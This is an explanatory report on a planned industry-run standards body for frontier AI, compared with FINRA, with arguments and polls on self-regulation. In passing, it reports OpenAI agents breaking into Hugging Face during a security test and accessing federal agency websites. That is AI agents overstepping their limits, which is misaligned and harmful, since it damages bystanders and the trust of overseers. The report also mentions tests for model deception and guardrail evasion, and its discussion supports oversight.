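# Self-regulation of frontier AI without government oversight: the plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA)

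## How three AI companies came to plan a regulator of their own

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is the tentative name of a private standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of Gemini, GPT and Claude, plan to create for companies building the most capable AI systems. The US technology news site The Information first reported the plan on 24 September 2026, in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. People familiar with the matter told the site that the companies meant to run the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Most later coverage repeats that report, which doesn't name its sources, so SAFA's design is known only as reported and may have changed since.

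A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Companies dispute which models qualify, because that determines whose models a regulator would examine. Self-regulation means that an industry's members write and apply their own rules. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that makes and enforces rules for its members, often with a government agency above it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms, is the American example that recurs throughout the SAFA story. Claims Journal (2026), carrying a Bloomberg story, describes FINRA as an industry-funded regulator outside the government that draws its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees securities markets.

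The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the U.S. Commerce Department, already tests some frontier models before release, by agreement with their developers. OpenAI's proposal for national rules, *a blueprint for a federal framework*, counts these tests among the pieces of a safety regime that the United States already has, along with state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

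### The improvised controls of summer 2026

The Trump administration had taken a hands-off approach to AI until the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials and business leaders. The administration's first attempt at a response faltered in May, when Trump postponed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk of xAI, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, had spoken with Trump over the preceding night and morning. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to risk the American lead over China. The May order is separate from the draft that stalled in August, although Zuckerberg and Sacks figure in the story of both.

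In June the government went much further and used export controls to block foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models. Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 altogether, then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without an established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment, so it first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public in July, after talks and testing with the Commerce Department.

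Both companies called the government's moves excessive. They had also learned that officials could hold up a product overnight without a written rule, so a standing regulator with known tests and a fixed review period began to look more predictable. Officials had their own reasons to want a regulator, and according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), they privately admitted that a total hands-off policy was untenable.

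### Hassabis's proposal of 14 July

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States establish a frontier AI standards body modeled on FINRA and overseen by the federal government. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would pay most of the cost, which Hassabis expected to be substantial because the body would have to hire scarce specialists and buy computing power for large-scale tests.

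The body would first choose a set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and fix a threshold on them. Any model above the threshold would count as "Frontier-class", wherever it was made and whether or not its developer had published it for anyone to run. Models below the threshold, such as those of most startups and universities, would be exempt. Developers would share Frontier-class models with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs to examine these models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safety guardrails.

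All of this would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis expected the body to revise its tests often, perhaps every quarter, and eventually to write some that the laboratories had never seen, so that nobody could tune a model to pass them. If the danger grew serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier laboratories.

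This design depends on the federal government. An industry association can ask its members to submit models for testing, but it cannot keep a non-member's model out of the American market. Only a government can make voluntary testing compulsory, which Hassabis thought could happen quickly.

Hassabis had spent months preparing for the proposal. According to his interview with Axios, he briefed the administration, rival laboratory heads and European officials before the essay appeared, and hoped the body would be running before the end of the year. *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* lists OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and the Block co-founder Jack Dorsey among those who praised the idea, and Claims Journal adds Musk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already asked for binding regulation by an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power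 to block unsafe models. The heads of the three companies therefore agreed on outside testing before release and differed mainly over who should hold the authority.

### The White House plan and the stalled order

Within a week of the essay, the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, according to unnamed sources in the Claims Journal story. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was examining it, but Trump had not yet done so. The plan called for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. It was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI companies tired of inconsistent treatment, and it would have given both industries a larger role in setting the standards.

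The people who described the plan could not say what tests the regulator would use or who would pay for it. It was also unclear what role the SEC would have in overseeing AI companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both still privately held. Competition with China led to disagreement over regulation. The Chinese company Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones, and officials sped up their work on clear rules in response. Sacks, who was still advising Trump, drew the opposite lesson and blamed the American push for government approval of models.

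A draft executive order followed, calling for a self-regulatory organisation for developers of state-of-the-art models. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported this on 27 August, citing two people who had seen the draft. A day later, *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) described the proposed body as a public-private organisation that would supervise the release of AI models. Both articles reported that progress had stalled.

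Accounts of why it stalled differ. The Chinese news agency Cailian Press (财联社) attributes this to too little support inside the administration, and adds that the AI industry had not reached a consensus. Its report, *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026), draws on earlier press coverage. Li Jia (李佳) instead blames public opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a detailed Chinese summary of The Information's September story.

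Zuckerberg's part is the better documented of the two. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that Zuckerberg raised concerns about the regulator in a call with Trump in the week of 17 August, shortly before news of the stall. *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026), which credits Business Insider, gives a milder account in which Trump called Zuckerberg, who did not ask him to scrap the plan but argued that the people appointed to the body should share Trump's light-touch approach.

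Sacks proposed a voluntary body instead, similar to the Motion Picture Association, which rates films without direct government enforcement. He mocked the FINRA approach, saying it would leave AI models queuing for approval, and said that Musk preferred the film-ratings approach. If so, Musk's position had shifted since July, when he praised Hassabis's plan. As Constantin pointed out, industry would run the regulator under either option, so the argument inside the White House was about the degree of self-regulation.

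*Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026), an article on an investment news site, gives a third account. It links the disappearance of the federal plan to separate calls that Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang made to the White House in the week before 17 September. The calls came too late to explain a stall that The Information had reported in August, but they could explain why the plan never recovered, since The News International still described it as alive on 4 September. The other two explanations are compatible, because an order may well lack support inside an administration when executives the president listens to oppose it. The public evidence does not show how much each of them mattered.

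### The companies continue without the government

Representatives of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been meeting regularly as a working group since July, according to Cailian Press, and had at first wanted a public-private arrangement under federal supervision. After the order stalled, the White House told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government stepped in any further, according to unnamed people cited in Li Jia's summary. No official seems to have confirmed this. Congress was moving slowly ahead of the November midterm elections, and Trump was unwilling to do anything that might slow the industry. The companies therefore kept the project but dropped the federal part. If Li Jia's account of the message is accurate, the government could still take a role later, and SAFA without oversight might be a first stage.

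During a security test that summer, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Pressure for a response rose quickly in September. On 12 September Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed the call. Two days later Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September, saying that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that began with Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Altman spoke in favour of coordination the same day at a conference in San Francisco. eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) quotes him as saying that the industry should make sure "we have enough time to do this safely". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer,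 also confirmed that the three companies had been in contact for weeks and had discussed a joint standards body. These statements are the firmest evidence that the project exists, because they come from a company and a named executive. They show that the companies were talking, but the details of the body's design come from the unnamed sources of 24 September.

### SAFA as reported

Li Jia lists four tasks for SAFA. It would support third-party testing of models before their release. It would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would specify how laboratories should carry out their existing voluntary safety promises, many of which are loosely worded. And it would set up a system for accrediting independent audit firms and individual auditors, so that developers could not use just anyone as an auditor. Cailian Press notes that the plan focuses on concrete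 testing and auditing rather than general ethical principles.

The same companies already have a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum set up a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety work. SAFA is meant to have more power to act than the Forum, and could take a direct part in testing and evaluation. One person who had been involved in the Forum's work was doubtful, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about a risk by founding a new organisation.

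Set beside the July proposal, the reported plan keeps much of the machinery and loses the government.

| | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | SAFA as reported, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | Federal | None |
| Who tests the models | The body itself, with federal agencies and the National Labs | Third parties, with SAFA's support; SAFA's own role in testing undecided |
| Which models | All above a benchmark threshold, open or closed, from any country | Those that meet criteria SAFA would write; Meta and many open-source developers not expected in the first round |
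| If a model fails | No formal penalty at first; later, no release in the US market | Unknown |
| Planned start | Before the end of 2026 | End of 2026 or early 2027 |

The working group had already discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. He was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz before serving as a senior White House adviser on AI from January 2025 to June 2026. The group also considered Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, the former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, and the investor David Friedberg. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, the founder and chief executive of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation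 and advises CAISI. Some of the candidates had not been approached, and the sources could not say whether all of them were still under consideration.

The names suggest that the companies want credibility with both parties in Washington and with safety researchers. They also show how small the pool of experts is, since Christiano has ties to one of the companies that SAFA would assess and to the government office whose work SAFA might duplicate.

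That overlap with CAISI was among the larger questions still open in September. Some members of the working group thought CAISI lacked the resources for the increasingly complex tests that frontier models need, and wanted to add evaluations to its work. It was still undecided whether SAFA should run these itself and how the two bodies would divide the work. The terms of membership were also undecided. Meta and the open-source developers could come under SAFA's standards later if their models became capable enough, but it is not clear what would oblige a company outside the body to take part. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, found no account of what SAFA could do to a member that broke its rules.

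Stan's article of 28 September appears to be the last substantial news of SAFA. The next day, Trump and a group of technology executives signed a voluntary accord on reviews of AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). The accord is separate from SAFA. As of early December 2026, the three companies do not appear to have announced a launch, a chief executive or a charter, although the earlier of SAFA's two target dates is only weeks away.

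## Whether safety should be left to the companies

On 29 September 2026, Trump told reporters outside the White House that AI developers "have to self-police". The same position had reportedly led the three companies to write their own rules. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reports that he also described widespread agreement on "self-regulation" among the executives who had just joined him for lunch. He was talking about that day's White House accord, not SAFA, and many of his critics were also responding to the accord. Their arguments also apply to SAFA, because the reported plan would leave the same decisions with much the same companies.

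### China, growth and the cost of delay

Trump, who takes advice from Huang and Sacks, wants to leave safety to industry mainly because of competition with China. *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that he wants unrestricted development so that the United States can outpace China and support an economy that increasingly depends on AI. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report his view that the race will have a winner and a loser, with no "second place".

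The China argument against government safety rules has three premises: the rules would slow American developers, Chinese developers would not slow down to match, and the lost ground would do more harm than the accidents the rules prevent. The first premise is plausible. Hassabis's proposal would have given a standards body up to 30 days with a model before its release, and a month matters when the leading companies replace their models every few weeks. But a 30-day test by SAFA would delay an American developer just as long. The China argument is therefore a reason to oppose slow tests, and it favors private tests over government ones only if they are faster.

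Trump's statements weaken the other two premises. He said on the same day that the United States was "leading by a lot", and a country with a long lead can slow down somewhat and stay ahead. The Chinese model Kimi K3 is better evidence that the lead is short, although White House officials responded to it by working faster on rules. As for whether China would slow down too, the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but Trump showed little interest in going further, asking "Why would I want to do anything?" since America was ahead. Nobody knows what China would have accepted in return for American restraint.

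The growth argument is similar. Spending on data centers has sped up the economy and lifted the stock market, and Trump warned voters not to "kill the Golden Goose". Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, answered in an NBC interview broadcast on 27 September that safeguards would not dramatically hinder the industry and that the risks were real (Reuters, in Geo News, *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation*, 2026). Neither man gave a figure for the cost. A safety review of a finished model would not stop anyone from building a data center, so most of the spending that drives growth today could continue unless investors came to expect much lower returns.

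Trump added that the country "automatically" has regulation through the Justice Department and the FBI. Those agencies investigate suspected crimes, usually after the fact, and neither tests models before release.

Founders and investors in San Francisco welcomed the hands-off policy for more commercial reasons. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026), an Associated Press story from the city's Tech Week, describes them as "ebullient". At a crowded event on 7 October, they said the government's approach would raise profits for companies building AI systems for defense and security. Kyle Stanford, a venture capital researcher at the data firm PitchBook, told an audience that Washington was allocating $1 trillion to defense, including $13.5 billion for autonomous systems and AI. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz organized Tech Week. Its head advises Trump on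 science and technology, and Sriram Krishnan, the reported candidate to run SAFA, used to be a partner there.

Their enthusiasm shows where investors expect to make money, but it is weak evidence that self-policing is safe. Most startups would also have fallen below the threshold in Hassabis's plan, so they would not have faced tests. The rule would have affected them indirectly if it delayed the frontier models they build their products on.

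### Expertise and speed

Another argument for self-regulation is that the models are so hard to understand that only their developers know enough to judge their safety, so an outside regulator would either miss real dangers or forbid harmless things. Expertise is scarce, and some of SAFA's planners doubted that CAISI had the resources for the job, but a government can fix that with more funding and hiring. The companies' own plan also depends on outsiders being able to do the work, since SAFA would support third-party testing and accredit independent auditors. And the Trump administration left its own officials less informed by cancelling earlier requirements for developers to share their safety test results with the federal government.

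Developers do not fully understand their models either. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own security test, and in late September the company disclosed that its agents had also accessed the websites of three federal agencies and tried to access an Australian government site. The people who knew these systems best failed to contain them. Outsiders might have done no better, but the incidents weaken the argument that developers' knowledge of their models is a reason to defer to them.

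Huang and Zuckerberg have both played down the danger of runaway AI, and both stress that each company is responsible for making sure its own products are safe. This is sensible for most products, because a company that sells something dangerous loses customers and may have to pay damages. It works less well when the victim is a bystander, as Hugging Face was in the July break-in involving OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face could not have protected itself by choosing another supplier.

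Safety and innovation do not always conflict. Shri Narayanan, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs. He told the Associated Press that innovation includes making models safer and more secure, as well as more capable. A rigid rule could keep a poor safety method in use while researchers are finding a better one. But companies that are able to improve safety may not do so if it means giving up a product launch.

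OpenAI has provided some evidence that AI companies will restrain themselves. On 28 September it cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns, and Altman told CNBC the next day that "pacing our progress" sometimes meant not training a model at all. No law forced the decision, so it was real self-restraint. But it came within days of embarrassing disclosures and a day before the White House lunch, while Congress was calling for stronger oversight. One decision made under that much scrutiny can't show how the company would behave under less.

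The industry's best argument is probably speed. A company can change its testing rules in a week, while a legislature may need years, by which time the technology has moved on. The usual example is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed before ChatGPT existed. Nick Clegg, a former member of the European Parliament who later became Meta's president of global affairs, told a conference in Amsterdam on 24 September that when generative AI arrived, lawmakers added new parts to the bill instead of asking whether they needed a different law. In *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*, Constantin (2026) quotes him calling the result "a dog's dinner" and warning that it could put European companies at a significant disadvantage.

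This is a strong argument against writing technical tests into a statute, but a much weaker one against a short law that requires testing and leaves the tests to a technical body, as Hassabis had proposed. A company that can tighten its rules in a week can loosen them just as quickly, and a statute is useful partly because it is harder to change.

### Who gains and who bears the harm

The central argument against self-regulation concerns incentives and does not depend on anyone at the companies being careless or dishonest. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that race dynamics drive frontier developers to make unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people". Pascal proposed legal liability, regulation and a change in the race.

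Suppose that releasing a model a month early is worth $100 million to a company but carries a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $50 billion in damage. The expected harm is $500 million, so the public would be better off if the company waited. But if the company would pay only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $50 million, so early release looks profitable. Competition strengthens the incentive to release early, because a company that waits may lose customers to one that does not.

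Gates had made a related point in August about companies replacing workers with AI. He said the companies were only responding to market incentives, which might conflict with what was best for society (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

A joint body such as SAFA could help with competition. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all agreed to wait for the same tests, none of them would lose business to the other two by being careful. Separate promises by each company cannot do this. However, developers outside SAFA could still take business from its members. The three companies would also still share the profits of early release while other people bore most of the damage. Pascal's proposal of legal liability would address that problem by making the company pay for more of the damage.

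Companies already face lost reputation, lawsuits and angry officials for some of their mistakes. The export controls in June must have been expensive for Anthropic, but they depended on a state willing to act. Leaving safety to the industry would remove that pressure.

Robin Jia, who teaches computer science at the University of Southern California, doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing". Jia argued that much depends on whether the leading laboratories' intentions match the public interest, and that the recent hacking incidents were a warning because the consequences of such failures will grow as models improve. On this view, a company that has handled minor incidents well has not yet shown that it can be trusted with much more capable systems.

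Clegg objected to self-regulation on political grounds. Asked in Amsterdam about Zuckerberg's reported resistance to a standards body modeled on FINRA, he said that he had left Meta at the beginning of 2025 and had not followed the comments. But he said the idea of "marking your own homework for the next 10, 20 years" was not going to last, because of an "almost pitchfork rebellion" against AI, most visible in cancelled data center projects. He expected the backlash to get worse without minimum standards of transparency, testing and accountability that applied to everybody, though he did not think those standards had to include testing before release.

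Clegg does not share the fears that drive much of the debate. A month later he called the industry's own warnings about AI "apocalyptic hyperbole" (Lester, 2026, *AI warnings by tech leaders are ‘apocalyptic hyperbole’, says Sir Nick Clegg*). His example shows that a person can think AI will never threaten humanity and still reject self-regulation.

SAFA would partly answer the complaint that AI companies mark their own homework, because people outside the companies would do at least some of the assessment. But the companies would still decide what counts as a pass, and SAFA would accredit the assessors. Its standards would also not apply to every company, at least in the first round.

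Gates wanted government to make safeguards compulsory. He said politicians and law enforcement had to help decide what safeguards and monitoring should look like, "and that has to be a required thing". He exaggerated when he said that "no one thinks self-regulation is enough", given what Trump and the San Francisco investors were saying that autumn. The claim is closer to the truth about the three companies behind SAFA, whose leaders had all asked for more than self-regulation.

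David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the voluntary approach "no substitute for hard law" in the Associated Press story from San Francisco. He pointed out that new generations of models now arrive only weeks apart. That speed is a reason for law rather than against it. A company that releases a new model every few weeks must decide just as often whether to keep its promises, and each time a competitor may be about to overtake it. Outsiders have little time to notice a broken promise before the next model replaces the one they were examining. A legal duty does not solve the problem of time, but it gives companies more to lose by breaking their promises.

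The same story reports that three researchers said OpenAI had fired them. They posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". Their account is one side of an employment dispute, but it points to a weakness in self-policing, which relies on employees being able to raise problems without losing their jobs.

### Whom the public would trust

Some opponents of self-regulation would object to it even if the companies did the job well. They argue that deciding how much risk is acceptable is as much a political choice as a technical one, and that the people who live with the risk should have a say. Executives answer to their companies' owners, not to voters. Clegg worried about this too, and said that a technology so expensive to build concentrates power in very few people.

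It is fair to reply that an elected president chose to leave safety to the companies and that voters can elect someone who disagrees, but people in other countries have no such vote. On 22 September, as Stan notes, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. An American private body would not be accountable to any of them.

Several polls of Americans bear on whether safety should be left to the companies. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, asked likely voters to choose between competing policies. The polling company Verasight asked about disputes between AI companies and the government in *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). The wording of its question on trust comes from its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle's *Ensuring the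 Consent of the Governed* (2026), written for the RAND Corporation, analyzed a somewhat older survey that offered people a wider choice of institutions.

| Source | Sample | Question or choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 US likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Government-led or company-led safety standards | 62% to 24%, with 14% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute | The same | Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | 65% to 22%, with 13% not sure |
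| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 2026 | Who should have the final say in AI safety disputes | Government 49%, AI companies 15% |
| Verasight | The same | "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | Government 30%, Anthropic 14% |
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults, March–April 2025 | As AI grows more capable, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" | "None of the above" was the most common answer; of those who picked an arrangement, more than half picked a partnership |

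Respondents preferred government control to company control in every poll that compared the two. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 67 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans chose government-led standards. Younger voters were less supportive of required review, and only half of those under 35 preferred it to voluntary review.

These polls have some limitations. The AI Policy Institute recruited people from online panels that anyone can join, and gave a margin of error of 4.2 points. It also made people choose between two sides. Its most lopsided result was 78 percent for mandatory standards against 8 percent for no regulation. In that question, the standards would prevent AI from helping to create bioweapons, while the alternative, which few people would pick, placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Verasight ran its survey while the government and Anthropic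 were fighting over a model, so the answers may partly reflect that fight. More than half of its respondents picked neither the government nor Anthropic on the trust question, even though it began "If you had to pick".

More people support having companies make the rules when a poll lets them choose more than one approach. In 2025 Gallup found that 54 percent wanted the government to make rules for private AI developers and about as many wanted the companies to work together on a shared set of rules, so a good number evidently wanted both. The SAFA companies could fairly cite this as support for joint standards, but not for using them in place of government standards.

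Several polls from the autumn show strong support for rules without settling who should write them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put support for independent safety standards for AI companies at 86 percent, but SAFA's founders and critics would no doubt disagree about whether its standards are independent. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more useful, because its respondents put the most trust in experts outside both the government and the industry. That supports creating a separate body, but not one that three AI companies create and run. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) summarizes a Harris poll for a Harvard research center, in which 74 percent of voters favored regulation by a bipartisan government agency.

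Americans do not trust their government much either. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll that found little confidence in either party to manage AI, and CBS News found that most people doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of the technology. By February 2026 Democrats had become more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). People can expect the government to do a poor job and still want it, rather than the companies, to make the final decisions. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65 percent said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 8 percent said too much.

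The RAND survey suggests why a mixed arrangement appeals to people. Sargent and colleagues used a regression, a statistical method that separates the influence of several factors, to see which attitudes went with which choice. For each extra point that people gave to the importance of monitoring AI, on a ten-point scale, the odds that they would choose private firms over "none of the above" fell by about 9 percent, while the odds of choosing a multinational partnership rose by about 23 percent. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI raised the odds of choosing private firms by about 11 percent, which fits Trump's argument, but raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14 percent. So worry about China did not turn people toward companies in particular. The survey question was about who should manage and operate advanced AI, which is not quite the same as who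 should write its safety rules.

Taken together, the views of poll respondents are closest to Hassabis's July proposal for a federally supervised body. SAFA would lack that supervision. It would also start with little goodwill, since only 9 percent of Verasight's respondents thought AI companies propose regulation in a genuine attempt to protect the public, while 43 percent thought such proposals mainly serve the companies.

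### A second-best measure or an early claim on the rules

The leaders of the three companies can answer that they asked for public rules and did not get them. Hassabis and Amodei had asked by July. Altman followed on 23 September at the UN Security Council, where, Stan reports, he promised a slower pace at OpenAI and asked for national and international standards for frontier AI. The private plan became public the next day. After signing the White House accord, Amodei said that AI carried "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

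The order of events supports this account. The companies first sought a public-private body, which they probably would not have done if they had only wanted to keep the government out. On this account, SAFA is a second-best measure, but some common testing is better than none while Congress and the White House do nothing.

A less generous but plausible reading is that the companies wanted a predictable regulator for commercial reasons after the improvised controls of the summer. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation agenda were calling his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. That motive is not dishonest, but it gives the companies a reason to favor rules that the industry finds acceptable. If Congress legislates later, it will be short of time and expertise, and may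 well copy whatever standards already exist. Whoever wrote those standards would then have shaped the law, and perhaps made it harder for smaller rivals to compete.

Some critics say Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown to please investors before selling shares to the public, and to prepare for midterm elections in which many voters opposed data centers. The timing fits this explanation but is weak evidence on its own. The companies also risked putting investors off by saying that their products may be dangerous and that they wanted to build them more slowly.

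The two readings can both be true, since three rival companies may have different motives, and so may the people inside each of them. The companies' conduct is better evidence of their motives than further public statements, especially when it requires them to give something up. A company would praise safety and offer to help write the standards whether it wanted effective rules or easy ones.

SAFA's charter, when it appears, should show whether SAFA is meant as a temporary substitute for public regulation. If it is, the charter would include a way to end or hand over SAFA's work, with a promise to pass its tests and results to a government regulator once one exists. People without ties to the founding companies would hold a majority on the board, and the founders could not veto standards. A charter that let the founders appoint the board and required their consent before any public body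 took over would suggest that SAFA is not meant to be temporary. SAFA's conduct in its first serious dispute would be stronger evidence, particularly if it found a problem in a founder's model shortly before release and published the finding.

Until SAFA has a charter, the best evidence of its purpose is what the companies ask of Congress. If they intend it as a stopgap, they can be expected to keep pressing for a law that could overrule it. If they tell legislators that SAFA makes such a law unnecessary, or that its members should automatically count as complying, it becomes much more likely that they intend it as a substitute for government oversight.

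## FINRA as the model, and the government's part in it

Hassabis and the White House planners both modeled their proposed AI regulator on FINRA, and both would have a federal agency oversee it. SAFA, as reported, would copy FINRA's private structure without the federal oversight. FINRA gets most of its powers from Congress or the SEC, which limits what SAFA could do alone.

This arrangement dates from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, with the SEC ready to step in. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said that the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" and hope never to use it. The Maloney Act of 1938 applied the same idea to the over-the-counter market, where dealers trade directly with each other instead of on an exchange. The act led to the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor.

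In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) recounts how self-regulation in the securities industry left gaps that Congress tried to close in 1975. Congress let the SEC review more of the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions, change those rules and write its own. A lightly supervised scheme became a closely supervised one, which offers some hope to people who see SAFA as a first stage. But the brokers' scheme had a statute and a supervisor from the start, so Congress only had to strengthen them.

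### How FINRA works, and what SAFA would have instead

A brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities, as Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. FINRA's rules therefore cover at least one side of virtually every securities transaction in the country. By contrast, a company that wants to list its shares can choose between the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, which have different rules. The law makes FINRA membership mandatory, whereas SAFA could only invite developers to join. A developer that disliked SAFA's standards could stay out, or leave, and still sell its models.

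FINRA drafts its own rules, on matters from fraud to the supervision of employees, but it needs the SEC's consent to keep them. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it while the public comments. A major change needs public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also edit the rules itself but rarely does, according to Thomas's follow-up article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). SAFA could change its rules faster because no outside body would have to approve them. But the rules would bind members only as far as they had agreed to them, and if SAFA weakened a test to suit a founder's launch date, no agency could restore the old one.

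The SEC also sets requirements for FINRA's board, where people from outside the industry must currently hold a majority. The board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and a public governor can't have a material business relationship with a member firm. SAFA's founders could easily copy that split and undo it just as easily.

Industry fees fund FINRA, whose $1.3 billion budget is almost as large as the SEC's. SAFA's members would presumably fund it too. But a SAFA founder that paid a third of the budget could threaten to leave, which a broker can't do to FINRA and stay in business. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to bond issuers paying the agencies that rate them, an arrangement that undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is a little unfair to a single standards body, because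 a bond issuer can shop around for a better rating. It would fit SAFA better if a rival body appeared, or if developers could choose among SAFA's accredited auditors.

FINRA's staff monitor firms, examine them and investigate suspected violations. FINRA can impose fines and restitution, suspend a broker, or bar one permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. If FINRA does nothing, the SEC can enforce the law directly.

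A permanent bar from FINRA ends a broker's business only because the law requires membership to trade. A company expelled from SAFA might lose some of its reputation, but it could keep its products on the market. It would also have no public agency to appeal to, which matters when SAFA's founders are judging their competitors. No report so far describes an appeals process for SAFA.

### FINRA's record

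Even with these powers, FINRA has a reputation for going easy on large firms. In *A FINRA for AI?*, a July Fortune article, Kahn (2026) collects the main complaints. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly criticized FINRA for serving the brokerages that fund it better than the investors it is meant to protect. Whistleblowers have accused it of doing little about problem brokers at major firms. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, has said that its fines are too low and that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay several million dollars occasionally than to meet their obligations.

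FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" as a warning to investors, but it did not apply the label to any firm in the first year, according to SLCG Economic Consulting. SLCG concluded that at least 13 firms should have received it, based on public records of client complaints, regulatory events and ties to brokers from expelled firms. SLCG advises firms that litigate over securities and may be inclined to find fault, but its finding that FINRA labeled no firms does not depend on its judgment.

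Supervision has become lighter still. FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates* reports that FINRA is moving certain firms from a four-year examination cycle to a six-year one, now gives advance notice of examinations as standard, and resolves more systemic problems informally. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, defends focusing on the "right outcome" rather than the number of cases and fines. A six-year cycle may suit a broker whose business changes slowly, but it would be useless for a company that releases a new model every few weeks.

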